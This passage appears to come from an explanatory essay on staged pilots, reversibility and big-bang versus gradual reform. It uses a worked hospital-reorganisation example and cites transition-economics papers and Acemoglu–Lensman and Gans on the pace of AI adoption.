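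All these studies are observational, so well-managed firms may both stage their projects and perform better. *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management* concludes that researchers still do not know which biases affect how firms use their options. The evidence gives an overseer good reason not to assume that f, the share of failed pilots after which an organisation continues, is zero, but it does not provide a precise estimate.

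### Gradual reform and the big bang

Eastern European governments faced a similar choice after communism fell. They could free prices, privatise companies and build new legal and financial systems all at once, which economists called a "big bang", or introduce the reforms gradually. Nobody knew how the reforms would turn out.

Dewatripont and Roland's *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995) compares gradual reform with a big bang in a mathematical model. Gradual reform can be easier to start, because people who doubt the whole package may accept a first step that they can still reverse. Early steps should also create groups who gain from reform and will support the next step. But reforms can depend on one another. Freeing prices does little good if companies have no reason to respond to them, so a half-reformed economy may perform worse than either the old system or the new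 one. The same authors' *Transition as a process of large‐scale institutional change* (1996) studies how uncertainty, political constraints and these interactions together affect the choice. Lecture slides by Grigoriadis list the interactions as an argument for a big bang.

A gradual start lets the overseer turn back, but this is valuable only if the overseer can learn something about the final result from the first steps. In the hospital example, the first two changes provide no evidence of how all three would perform together. Running morning admission alone for six months, and then with pooled theatre time for another six, would still lose about 3 points on the scale where success is worth 100, as much as the pilot. If the overseer had good reason to adopt the proposal anyway, it would be better to introduce all three changes together. Otherwise, the better choice is a pilot of the whole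 proposal, which keeps the option to turn back without separating changes that depend on one another.

Partial reform can also discredit a good plan. *Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang?"* examines why governments that promise to free prices often keep their "temporary" controls. If people expect prices to rise later, they hoard goods, which makes shortages worse. The reforming government may then look like a failure and lose power before it finishes. The paper presents this as a strong argument against freeing prices gradually. Similarly, the hospital's staff might refuse the last change after enduring a year of poor results, even in World A.

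*The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that supporters of both big-bang and gradual reform want to make the reforms irreversible. A big bang moves so fast that a later government would find it hard to go back, while gradual reform builds support at each stage. The 1993 version of Dewatripont and Roland's paper adds that gradual reform may attract more investment, because companies have less reason to wait and see, and that this investment makes the reforms harder to reverse. An overseer who still doubts a proposal wants to be able to stop it, so they should watch for the same process in a staged trial. Each stage may bring new equipment, contracts and job titles, and people who would lose by going back.

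### When stopping does not restore the starting point

So far we have assumed that the hospital can undo a failed reorganisation in three years. Suppose instead that it can't go back, because experienced ward nurses have left and it has converted the old wards to other uses. The loss in World B then lasts for the full ten years and rises from 40 to 133. To justify going ahead, a pass has to be 5.3 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, instead of 1.6 times. The value of the pilot falls from 9.8 to 2.3. Keeping the old system recoverable is therefore worth about 7.5 to the hospital, or two and a half times the cost of the pilot.

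*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies this problem for whole economies adopting a technology such as generative AI. In the model, the technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause serious harm, and society learns about the risk over time. If the technology proves harmful, some industries already using it may be unable to stop. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

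Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, if the harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. They justify that assumption by noting that more capable systems would do more damage if people misused them or if they threatened human survival. Suppose, as a simplified example, that adopting a technology this year gains 1, with a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful. If it is harmful and already in use, nobody can remove it, and next year it does damage equal to five times its productivity. By waiting a year, society would learn whether it is safe. If productivity next year is 1.5, the expected damage from adopting now is 0.1 × 5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1. If productivity next year is 3, the expected damage is 1.5, and waiting is better.

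Without regulation, companies will adopt AI too quickly if they do not pay for the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation made with AI, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They find that a rule applying equally to every industry helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

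In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replied that the conclusion depends on how society learns about harms. If people discover harms only by using the technology, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption may reveal problems sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Gans also notes that caution has drawbacks. In one study, patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it emerged that product liability law might be extended.

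The two papers make different assumptions about where information comes from and whether adoption is reversible, so they disagree less than they seem to. For the hospital, waiting would help only if other hospitals tried something similar or a better simulator became available. Otherwise, somebody has to run 111 to learn how it performs. This supports Gans's case for learning by doing, but the whole hospital doesn't need to take part. A small, reversible pilot would provide the information while avoiding most of the irreversible harm that concerns Acemoglu and Lensman.

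### Rules for the overseer

The overseer should fix the stopping criteria before the pilot begins. For the hospital, this means writing down the specialty, the length of the pilot, the measure of performance and the result that counts as a pass. The two worlds are so far apart that any pass mark between about 0.40 and 0.70 would separate them well, so people who disagree about the proposal should still be able to agree on one. They should also name a decision-maker whose career does not depend on the project. If the pilot fails but suggests a different plan, the overseer can consider that plan as a new proposal with its own budget. The hospital can then use what it learned without letting the original project continue under a new goal.

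The overseer should also keep current practice recoverable until the evidence justifies giving it up. The hospital could keep the old rosters and theatre schedule up to date, lend nurses to the pilot instead of transferring them permanently, and set aside money for going back. It could rehearse the return for a day, since an untested plan may not work. Some steps, such as converting a ward, are irreversible even if the reorganisation as a whole looks reversible, so the hospital should leave them until last.

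The more of the possible harm would be permanent, the less exposure the overseer should allow at each stage and the more stages it should require before full adoption. After one pass, the probability of World A is 67 per cent. If the hospital can undo a failed reorganisation, adopting the proposal now is worth 53, and running a second pilot first lowers this to 49. If the failure would be permanent, adopting now is worth only 22, and a second pilot in another specialty raises this to 46. These figures assume that the second pilot has the same cost and accuracy as the first and that its errors are independent.

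The pilot may also do permanent harm, for example to patients. Suppose this harm is proportional to the share of the hospital's surgery in the pilot, and a failure of the whole reorganisation would mean a loss of 133. A single pilot would then be worth running only if it covered less than about 2.4 per cent of the hospital's surgery. With two pilots in succession, each could cover up to about 7 per cent, because the second makes a disastrous adoption much less likely. To stay within these limits, the hospital should reduce the number of patients or operating days rather than leave out one of the three changes.
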